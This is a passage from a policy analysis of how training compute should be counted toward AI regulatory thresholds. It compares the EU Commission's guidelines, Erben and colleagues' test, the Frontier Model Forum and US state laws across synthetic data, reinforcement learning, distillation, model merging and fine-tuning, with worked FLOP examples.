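By the simple formula, training on a token takes six operations per parameter, while generating one takes about two because it needs only the forward pass. But developers often generate more tokens than they train on. If a model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, generation takes about 2k operations per parameter for every six used in training. The two are equal when k is three. When k is ten, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

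With synthetic data, k rises because developers discard weak samples. Erben and colleagues mention keeping the best 1 of 10 answers, or the best 1 of 100. If the same model generates the answers and learns from them, generation takes 77% of the operations in the first case and 97% in the second.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it has to generate its own material. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes DeepSeek's method for R1, in which the model answers the same question several times. If the model learns from every attempt in full, k is only one and generation takes a quarter of the operations. But the attempts can be very long. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, mentions attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

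AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Before each move, it ran its network many times to explore how the game might continue. This gave it a better move than a single run would have given, and it then trained on that move. According to Erben and colleagues, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11. Generation therefore took about 540 times as much computation as training, and counting only the training steps would have covered less than 0.2% of the total.

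Generation also makes the hardware method less reliable, because chips are less efficient at it. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints, a chip does half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A developer that split its chip-hours equally between the two would do a third of its operations in reinforcement learning. If it applied the pre-training utilisation to all its chip-hours, it would overstate the total by a third.

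A single total can also cover very different uses of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into generating attempts, updating parameters and running the models that score the attempts. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report this split along with the total. A regulator would need the same split to apply any rule that treats the three uses differently.

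### The JRC study's two questions

Erben and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether an ambiguous technique counts:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

They count the computation if the answer to either question is yes.

Erben and colleagues count AlphaGo Zero's search as training compute, even though it changed no parameters, because the moves it produced reflected what the program could do at that point in training and would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues also count reinforcement learning in which a language model's outputs determine what it trains on next.

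Erben and colleagues treat reusable synthetic data, such as a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, like a data set written by people, because a developer can store it for years and train many models on it. They count the computation a model uses to learn from the data, but not the computation used to generate it.

They have practical reasons too. An auditor can't easily tell which parts of a data set a model wrote, or which model wrote them. The developer may not know how many samples the data's maker threw away. UltraFeedback, a public data set of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose owners had not disclosed their compute.

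The test becomes harder to apply in preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Erben and colleagues work through the case of Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI:

1. The developer collects prompts.
2. Several outside models answer them, and so does a fixed copy of Tülu called the reference model.
3. Another model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers.
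4. The developer pairs better answers with worse ones.
5. The reference model calculates how probable it finds each answer.
6. Training adjusts Tülu to favour the better answer in each pair, using the reference model's probabilities as a baseline.

Erben and colleagues count only the last two steps. The reference model's probabilities are useless for training any other model, whereas another developer could reuse the prompts, answers and grades. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and the reference model's forward pass takes two, so for 150 million tokens:

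8 × (405 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

This is about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the underlying model, far below the study's 20% allowance. Tülu's average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

The test is weakest in its treatment of the answers that Tülu's own reference model wrote. These came from the model in training, at its current level of ability, much as AlphaGo Zero's moves did, so they should count if the question about current state is read literally. Erben and colleagues exclude them because they are reusable, but reusability is a matter of degree, and another Go program could also have learned something from AlphaGo Zero's moves.

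The count can also depend on when grading happens. If a fixed model grades answers in advance and the developer stores the grades, the study treats the grading as reusable data and excludes it. If the same model grades attempts during reinforcement learning, the study counts the operations it uses. A developer near a threshold could therefore lower its count by generating and grading more material before training starts. Quality would suffer, because stored answers no longer match what the model would produce once it has improved.

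Cursor's Composer 2.5 is also hard to classify under this test. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In one method, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program passes its tests again. Cursor made these tasks to suit the model's current ability, which suggests counting the computation used to make them, but the tasks could also train any other coding model, which suggests leaving it out. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version, so the choice could noticeably change the total.

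### What the Commission counts

Excluding reusable synthetic data conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but keep their recommendation. The Commission followed the recital, as it had in the AI Office's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*.

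Under the final guidelines, a developer that trains on synthetic data the public can't access must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. In the European Commission's example, where the developer keeps 10 of every 100 samples, generation would make up 77% of the operations if the same model generated the samples and learned from them. Under Erben and colleagues' test, only the remaining 23% would count.

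The guidelines don't explicitly mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. But these attempts are synthetic data that the public can't access, and they contribute to the model's capabilities. Either reason should be enough to count them.

The Commission does not require developers to count the computation used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores attempts. It gives no specific reason. One possible reason is that a developer can use the same reward model to train several other models, which makes it hard to assign the computation to one of them. But reward models can matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers credited a general-purpose verifier and reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training a reward model can also require millions of generated answers.

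The exemption covers only training the reward model. Running it to score attempts contributes to the main model's capabilities, so it probably counts under the Commission's general rule.

| Computation | Parameter updates only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from generated material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes, by its general rule |
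| Private, reusable synthetic data | No | No | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | No | No | No |
| Training a fixed reward model | No | No | No |
| Running it to score attempts | No | Yes | Probably |

Some reward models keep learning alongside the main model. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train both models when each improves the other. The Commission does not make this distinction in its exemption, so its approach is more lenient here.

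The Frontier Model Forum's brief has no rule for counting synthetic data or the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its compute estimates, so a model trained on a lot of private synthetic data could be below 10^25 FLOP in its database but above that threshold under EU rules.

The Commission's rule applies to private data regardless of who generated it, but a developer that buys data may not know how much the seller discarded. If the seller kept one sample in 100 and the buyer assumes one in 10, the buyer's estimate of the compute used to generate the data will be too low by a factor of ten. The AI Office's draft explicitly allowed reasonable estimates in such cases, provided the developer documented its method. The final guidelines rely instead on the general 30% margin and the developer's best judgement. Erben and colleagues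 wanted a rule that treats data the same whether developers buy it or generate it themselves. The Commission's rule does so in principle, but buyers have to guess at a figure that developers generating their own data know exactly.

Both groups also leave some borderline cases unsettled. Epoch AI points out that the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to judge which web pages are good enough to train on. A model that filters pages produces no training data, so the Commission's rule on synthetic data doesn't apply, although its general rule on capabilities might. Erben and colleagues would exclude filtering from the count as data preparation.

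### When a firm publishes its own data

The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This makes sense for text that somebody else generated and posted online, because a developer that collects billions of web pages can't find out which of them a model wrote or how many operations it used to generate each one.

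The exemption's wording also covers data that a developer generates and publishes itself. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. Its total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If it publishes the data, it can argue that the total is only 8 × 10^24. Publishing the data doesn't change the model, and the Commission's reason for the exemption doesn't apply because the developer has exact records of the compute it used to generate the data.

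The guidelines set no date by which the data must be public, so a developer might try to publish it shortly before notification is due. They also don't cover the case where a developer publishes only the 10 samples it kept. The other 90 are still private, which is a reason to count them. But the Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and if the good ones are exempt, a developer could argue that the rest should be too.

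A developer that publishes its data lets competitors use it. This hurts the developer less if it no longer needs the data or if rivals already have something similar. One argument for rewarding publication is that it gives academics and smaller firms useful data and lets outsiders see what went into the model. But changing which models need safety testing is a poor way for the Commission to encourage openness.

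A better rule would exempt public synthetic data only if the developer and its affiliates did not generate it. Casper and colleagues come close to this rule by exempting open resources but counting the compute a project uses to prepare its own data. Two unrelated firms could still generate data for each other and publish it, but they would have to coordinate, and their records might show that they did.

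### How much compute these methods use

The amounts vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that using GPT-4o, a stronger model, to generate synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. If a developer used the same proportion for a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, above the EU threshold, and 9 × 10^24 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' test, below it.

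Reinforcement learning greatly improved a DeepSeek model's mathematics score with about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone, improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition over 8,000 training steps. This training would add roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to the base model's 3.3 × 10^24, leaving the total well below the EU threshold.

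OpenAI's o1 seems to have gained even more for its compute. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, which it believes was o1's starting point. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer when answering, rather than from training.

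Figures published in December 2026 support the comparison. The previous month, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits on AI development that would partly depend on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his post, lists these examples:

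| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as expected if they share a pre-training run. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. The figures show that pre-training accounts for only part of what these models can do, but they don't show how much compute reinforcement learning used.

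### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, which is mostly reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. Growth at this rate can't last long, because a developer that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would reach parity within five months and soon need more chips than it has. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, attributed major gains in capability to developers' increased use of reinforcement learning.

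Cursor provided one of the few public figures from 2026. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same base. If that means 20 times the compute, reinforcement learning went from more than 5% of pre-training compute to more than 100% in one version. Digital Applied concludes that the same has happened at frontier laboratories generally, but a single coding model is weak evidence for that.

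Less direct evidence comes from Kantrowitz (2026), who reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data company that serves Google DeepMind and Meta, now involves reinforcement learning. But this is a share of one supplier's work, and a project that employs many people may use little compute.

Studies differ on how far reinforcement learning's share of compute should rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that took models from different points in pre-training and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on reinforcement learning. With small budgets, most of the compute was best spent on pre-training, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for weak pre-training. With larger budgets, the best share for reinforcement learning grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026)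 finds that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. The smallest model in the first paper has only 20 million parameters, so neither result is a safe guide to what frontier developers do.

Better methods could also reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs. Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, reinforcement learning could use a smaller share of training compute and still contribute as much to the model's abilities.

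The effect on a narrow counting rule can be large. Suppose a developer always uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and its model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from in reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only parameter updates would give these results:

| Share of compute used for reinforcement learning | Parameter updates (FLOP) | Part of the total covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 96% |
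| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 62% |
| 75% | 8.5 × 10^24 | 42% |

In the last row, the developer has used twice as much compute as the EU threshold, but its count is below the threshold. The undercount is smaller if the model learns from every token it generates. At a 75% share, the count would then be 1.6 × 10^25. A narrow rule would therefore favour methods that generate a lot and learn from little of it, such as AlphaGo Zero's search.

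Counting the attempts closes this gap, and both Erben and colleagues and the Commission would count them. But every operation would still count equally toward the total, however useful it was, and o1's extra training appears to have improved it far more than additional pre-training would have improved GPT-4o. Models can also become more capable while staying below a threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing Kaplan, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Those models would be below the American threshold, unless Anthropic's figures leave out generated attempts that a regulator would include.

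## Distillation and models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can gain most of the teacher's abilities with a small fraction of the teacher's compute. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. A counting rule therefore has to specify how much of the teacher's compute, if any, to include in the student's total.

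### The three costs

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation, it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token that could have come next, which carry more information. The developer works in four steps:

1. It trains a teacher, or takes one that already exists.
2. It runs the teacher on the training text and collects the teacher's probabilities at each position.
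3. It runs the student on the same text and measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to narrow the gap.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, split the cost into three parts. With two operations per parameter for a forward pass and six for training, their formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

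N_S and N_T are the active parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are their training token counts. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher and train the teacher.

Running the teacher takes N_T ÷ 3N_S times as many operations as training the student, where N_T and N_S are the teacher's and student's parameter counts. A teacher with more than three times the student's parameters therefore takes more operations to run than the student takes to train. A developer can spread this compute over several students by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them.

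In a looser form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. Epoch AI classes this as synthetic data, while the Frontier Model Forum calls it distillation. It usually takes less compute, because the teacher writes far fewer tokens than a student reads in pre-training.

### What each rule counts

The European Commission exempts the compute used to train teacher models in distillation, but not the compute used to run them. A teacher's forward passes count as synthetic data generation if they generate private text, and should count under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities if they supply probabilities.

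Erben and colleagues also count only the compute used to run a "frozen" teacher, one whose parameters no longer change. Their test excludes text that the teacher writes, because it is reusable, but includes the teacher's probabilities, on the grounds that they are specific to one student. This distinction is doubtful because a developer could store a teacher's probabilities and use them to train many students, a case that Busbridge and colleagues consider. In their annex, Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that still need work.

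Casper and colleagues would count all three uses of compute, but their exemption for free public resources would presumably exclude the training of a teacher model that anyone can download.

California's SB 53 counts only the model's own training and doesn't mention distillation, so a teacher's compute appears to fall outside the student's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The state would have needed to know only that the teacher was a frontier model, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's. Legislators later rewrote the act to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no such clause.

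Suppose a firm trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. It uses the teacher to train a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which it sells to the public. Both models learn from 20 trillion tokens, and the teacher has about 420 billion active parameters, ten times as many as the student. If the teacher supplies probabilities for all the student's tokens, running it takes

2 × (420 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

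If it only writes 100 billion tokens of private text for the student's post-training, running it takes about 8 × 10^22.

| Rule | Total if the teacher supplies probabilities (FLOP) | Total if the teacher writes 100 billion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
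| Casper and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |

In the middle column, running the teacher is enough to put the student above the EU threshold, so the Commission's exemption for the teacher's training doesn't change the student's status. In the right-hand column, the student is below the threshold only because of the exemption. No total reaches the American threshold. New York's original clause wouldn't have applied either, because the teacher used less than 10^26 FLOP.

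### Should the student's total include the teacher?

The teacher's training should arguably count because it largely determines what the student can learn. If it doesn't count, a firm can keep its largest models in-house and sell only their students. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A firm could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher it never sells, and then the 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example would not count toward any regulated model.

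But adding the teacher's full training compute overstates what the student can do. Busbridge and colleagues ran experiments on students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training with the same total compute always produced a better model of the same size. A student with a three-part total of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be weaker than a model of its size that used that much compute on ordinary training. Counting only the student's training understates what it can do, at least for modest budgets, where distillation beats ordinary training with the same student compute. A fair figure would be somewhere in between. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, though, and the models were much smaller than those near a threshold.

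They also found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Once the teacher becomes too strong for the student to imitate well, the student's results get worse. Under a rule that includes the teacher's training, a developer that chose too strong a teacher would report more compute for a weaker student.

Small student models are a more practical problem. A phone-sized model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have a total above 5 × 10^25 if it learned from the teacher in the example, so its developer would have to test it like a frontier model.

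Another objection is double counting. If the teacher has ten students and each student's total includes the teacher's training, the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP is counted ten times. This would be a serious error in a limit on a firm's or a country's total compute. It matters less for a threshold that applies to one model at a time, because a student is no less capable when the same teacher has other students. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would avoid double counting, but it has the same flaw as dividing shared research among models.

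Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably measure how much of a student model's ability comes from compute spent on another model. New York's original clause avoided this problem by relying on which model was the teacher instead of how much of its compute to add. The clause's $5 million minimum would have exempted the phone-sized model. A regulator could also apply the threshold to the teacher itself, whether or not the firm releases it.

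### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the smaller models' training would leave out all the compute used for Behemoth.

Epoch AI notes that one of the students, Llama 4 Maverick, was technically "codistilled", which usually means that a developer trains the teacher and the student at the same time. A forward pass can then be a step in the teacher's own training and also produce probabilities for the student. The Commission exempts training the teacher but not running it, and its guidelines don't settle how to count a forward pass that does both. Forward passes make up two of the six operations in training, so up to a third of Behemoth's training compute could depend on the answer. Erben and colleagues would include the teacher's whole training if each model helped to improve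 the other, but only the forward passes if Behemoth learned nothing from Maverick.

Since Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, outsiders can't easily work out how much compute is at stake.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

The best-known example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek said in the same passage that the total excludes earlier research and experiments, but people often repeated it without that caveat.

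The Allen Institute for AI cites the V3 figure in *Olmo 3* (2025) as an example of reducing training cost to a single number. For its own 32-billion-parameter model, it reports calendar time instead, about 56 days on 1,024 chips. A small part of that work, comparing four learning rates (how far each step shifts the parameters), took about 37,000 chip-hours. That is more than seven times the figure for all of V3's post-training.

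DeepSeek also trained V3 on data generated by other models. It used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to generate reasoning data and its older model V2.5 to generate data for tasks such as creative writing. It also trained expert models for fields such as mathematics and code, and used them to produce examples for V3. DeepSeek doesn't specify how much of this work the 5,000 chip-hours include. At the speed of V3's pre-training, 5,000 chip-hours are enough to train on about 28 billion tokens. That would probably cover V3's own fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples, but leave little for training several expert models.

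DeepSeek later disclosed what R1 had taken. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data:

512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that is about $295,000, which would raise V3's cost by 5%, from $5.58 million to $5.87 million. If the internal teacher cost about as much as the published R1, its reinforcement learning was not a large hidden expense. The research and experiments that DeepSeek left out are more likely to have been one. The $5.576 million is therefore a plausible cost for the final run, but it is misleading as the cost of developing the model.

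V3 and R1 also show how double counting can arise within one firm. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If the internal teacher had the same base, adding its full training to V3's total would count that pre-training twice. Even with the base counted twice and both R1 and V2.5 included, V3's total would be about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. This total includes 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP for V2.5, the most it would have used with 21 billion active parameters if it learned from no more tokens than V3 did.

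The disclosure also casts doubt on the estimate, used by Epoch AI and by Erben and colleagues, that R1's extra training took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours could reach that total only if every chip ran at almost its full 8-bit speed throughout. The total is between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or at most about 2% of pre-training compute, if the chips used 16-bit arithmetic at the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning.

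### Learning from a rival's model

DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models as teachers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of distillation attacks. IAPS is a think tank that favours government action on the problem.

The Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's view in a February 2026 brief. It calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive open-source licence. The developer may then have access to the teacher's probabilities or internal activity. In "adversarial" distillation, the student's developer has only the teacher's outputs and often breaks the owner's terms of use by training on them. The Forum mainly worries that the student will acquire dangerous abilities without the teacher's safety measures, but its members also have a commercial interest, since they own many of the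 models that others copy. The brief doesn't discuss how to count the compute. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts at adversarial distillation, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

When a developer trains a model on a rival's answers, the European Commission would count the forward passes that generated them, because the answers are private synthetic data. Only the rival knows exactly how much compute that took, so the developer has to guess, but the uncertainty matters little. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would total 65 billion tokens at an assumed 5,000 tokens each. Generating them would take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP if Claude had 100 billion active parameters, or 1.3 × 10^23 if it had a trillion. Even the higher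 figure is only 1.3% of the EU threshold, well within the Commission's 30% margin of error.

Training the teacher takes far more compute, and the student's developer knows even less about how much. If the rule included the teacher's training and the teacher was Claude Opus 4, for example, any figure in Epoch AI's range would put the student above the EU threshold, but the developer would have to guess whether it also passed the American one. The Commission's exemption avoids this problem.

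Developers may also report dishonestly. A developer that broke a rival's terms of use by distilling its model would have to admit the breach to report the compute, so a regulator would do better to ask the teacher model's owner.

The student's own training compute still gives some indication of its abilities. The Forum says those abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and partly on the compute available for training. IAPS similarly cites Anthropic as saying that large-scale distillation attacks still require substantial compute. But a student can gain a lot from a modest number of good answers, and a count of operations doesn't measure the quality of those answers.

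### Merged and joined models

Developers can also build a model directly from other models' parameters. They can average several sets of parameters into one, or keep the sets separate and join them in a mixture-of-experts model. More loosely, they can leave the models independent and use a router to send each question to one of them.

As with merged versions of a single model, the European Commission adds up all the compute, the Frontier Model Forum does so only if the developer trains the combination further as a whole, and Erben and colleagues count any shared base once. For joined models, though, Erben and colleagues suggest taking only the component with the most compute. For ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the results are:

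| How the developer combines them | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages ten independent models | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, read literally |
| Averages ten models that share a base of 9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25, if the base counts once | 1.9 × 10^25 | 10^25, read literally |
| Joins them and trains the result with 10^24 more | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |
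| Puts a router in front of separate models | 10^25 each | 10^25 each | 10^25 each |

The AI Act's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would not cover any of the ten models behind a router, however well they work together.

Erben and colleagues suggest a far lower compute total for joined models than for averaged ones, reasoning that joined models mostly draw on abilities their components already had. This is odd, because averaging ten models leaves a model the size of one, while joining them keeps all ten sets of parameters. The suggestion also departs from their main rule on parameter updates. And they do add up the compute of each model when a developer fuses separately trained models for text and images.

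Erben and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the largest component could let developers hide compute. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combined into one would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, although training them took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. They see no evidence that developers do this or that it would be efficient, and they would reconsider if that changed.

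The Commission's rule that a model's total includes the compute used to train its starting parameters can conflict with the Commission's exemption for distillation. Suppose the firm in the earlier example cuts some layers out of its 5 × 10^25 FLOP teacher, starts a student from the remaining parameters, and then distils the full teacher into it with 10^24 FLOP. The rule on starting parameters gives a total of at least 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The exemption for parent models gives 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to run the teacher. To defend the lower total, a provider could cite the Commission's statement that the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Counting the teacher's training is the better reading, because that training produced the parameters the student starts from. The guidelines don't explain whether a student that keeps only half the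 teacher's layers should count all of that training or half of it.

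## Fine-tuning and further training of an existing model

Developers often keep training a model after they release it, to update it or to build specialised versions. They sometimes also publish its parameters so that other firms can train it further. A counting rule has to specify whether this training adds to the model's original compute total or starts a new one. If another firm does the training, it also has to specify which firm is responsible for the result.

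### When the same developer keeps training

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pre-training run starts. All later work on the model by the developer or on its behalf, including further training, belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release. The Commission reasons that developers constantly rework earlier models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

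The count therefore grows with each update. Suppose a developer releases a model after 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training and then makes three updates, each using 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total rises to 9.1 × 10^24, then 9.7 × 10^24, then 1.03 × 10^25. The third update takes the model over the EU threshold, and the developer has to notify the Commission once it knows this will happen.

Recital 111 weakens this reading by describing cumulative compute as computation for improving a model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release doesn't count. The Commission could reply that each update happens before the updated version is deployed. That reply is sensible, but it fits poorly with the Commission's view that the updated version is still the same model.

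According to Orrick, under an earlier draft a developer's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model. Under the final text, the developer updates its existing documentation instead of starting again. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. A developer that released a model in early 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 can therefore claim the 2027 deadline for the new version too.

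### Several products from one base

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes three products from it, for conversation, programming and mathematics, using another 10^24 for each. Including pre-training, each product took 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, but the family took 1.1 × 10^25, above it. The Commission's broad definition of a model suggests the higher figure. Its general rule on capabilities suggests the lower one, because the training for the programming version contributed nothing to the conversational one. The guidelines don't resolve the conflict. Counting each version separately better measures what any one of them can do.

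In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum would require a report only on the best variant every six months or so, because it thinks that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. The developer could choose the best variant by benchmark scores or by its own overall judgement.

This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but the variant that performs best on average may not be the most dangerous. A version trained on biology could score lower on general benchmarks and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. The Forum acknowledges that variants can have qualitatively different capabilities, but it lets developers decide whether to write extra reports on particular variants. A regulator could still avoid most of the repeated testing by requiring reports only on the best variant and on any other that does markedly better in a listed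 area of risk.

California leaves more to the developer's judgement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer toward the total. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to write down a test.

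### When another firm does the training

A firm that further trains someone else's model is a downstream modifier. The European Commission regards it as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

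The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more operations for a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters. A fixed limit could therefore cover only the larger model's modification, even though both models were trained on the same data.

Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters anyone can download, shows how high the limit is:

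(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

By the simple formula, this is enough compute to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. That would take about 8.7 million chip-hours at the speed Meta achieved, or $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. A firm that spends $1 million fine-tuning Llama for medical questions is far below the limit. The choice of counting method matters only for a firm close to the limit. Using the hardware estimate of 4.5 × 10^25 raises the limit to 1.5 × 10^25, so a modification of 1.4 × 10^25 would make the firm a provider under the simple formula but not under the hardware estimate.

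Many firms won't know the original figure. If a modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

These substitutes are usually much stricter than the real limit, which is a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is about a quarter of the real limit. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and not classed as a systemic risk, it is about a ninetieth. Firms that build on a model therefore usually face a stricter limit when its developer keeps the compute secret, which gives them a reason to estimate that compute and to favor a high estimate.

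A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. In its questions and answers, the Commission describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently pass the limit and call it mainly forward-looking.

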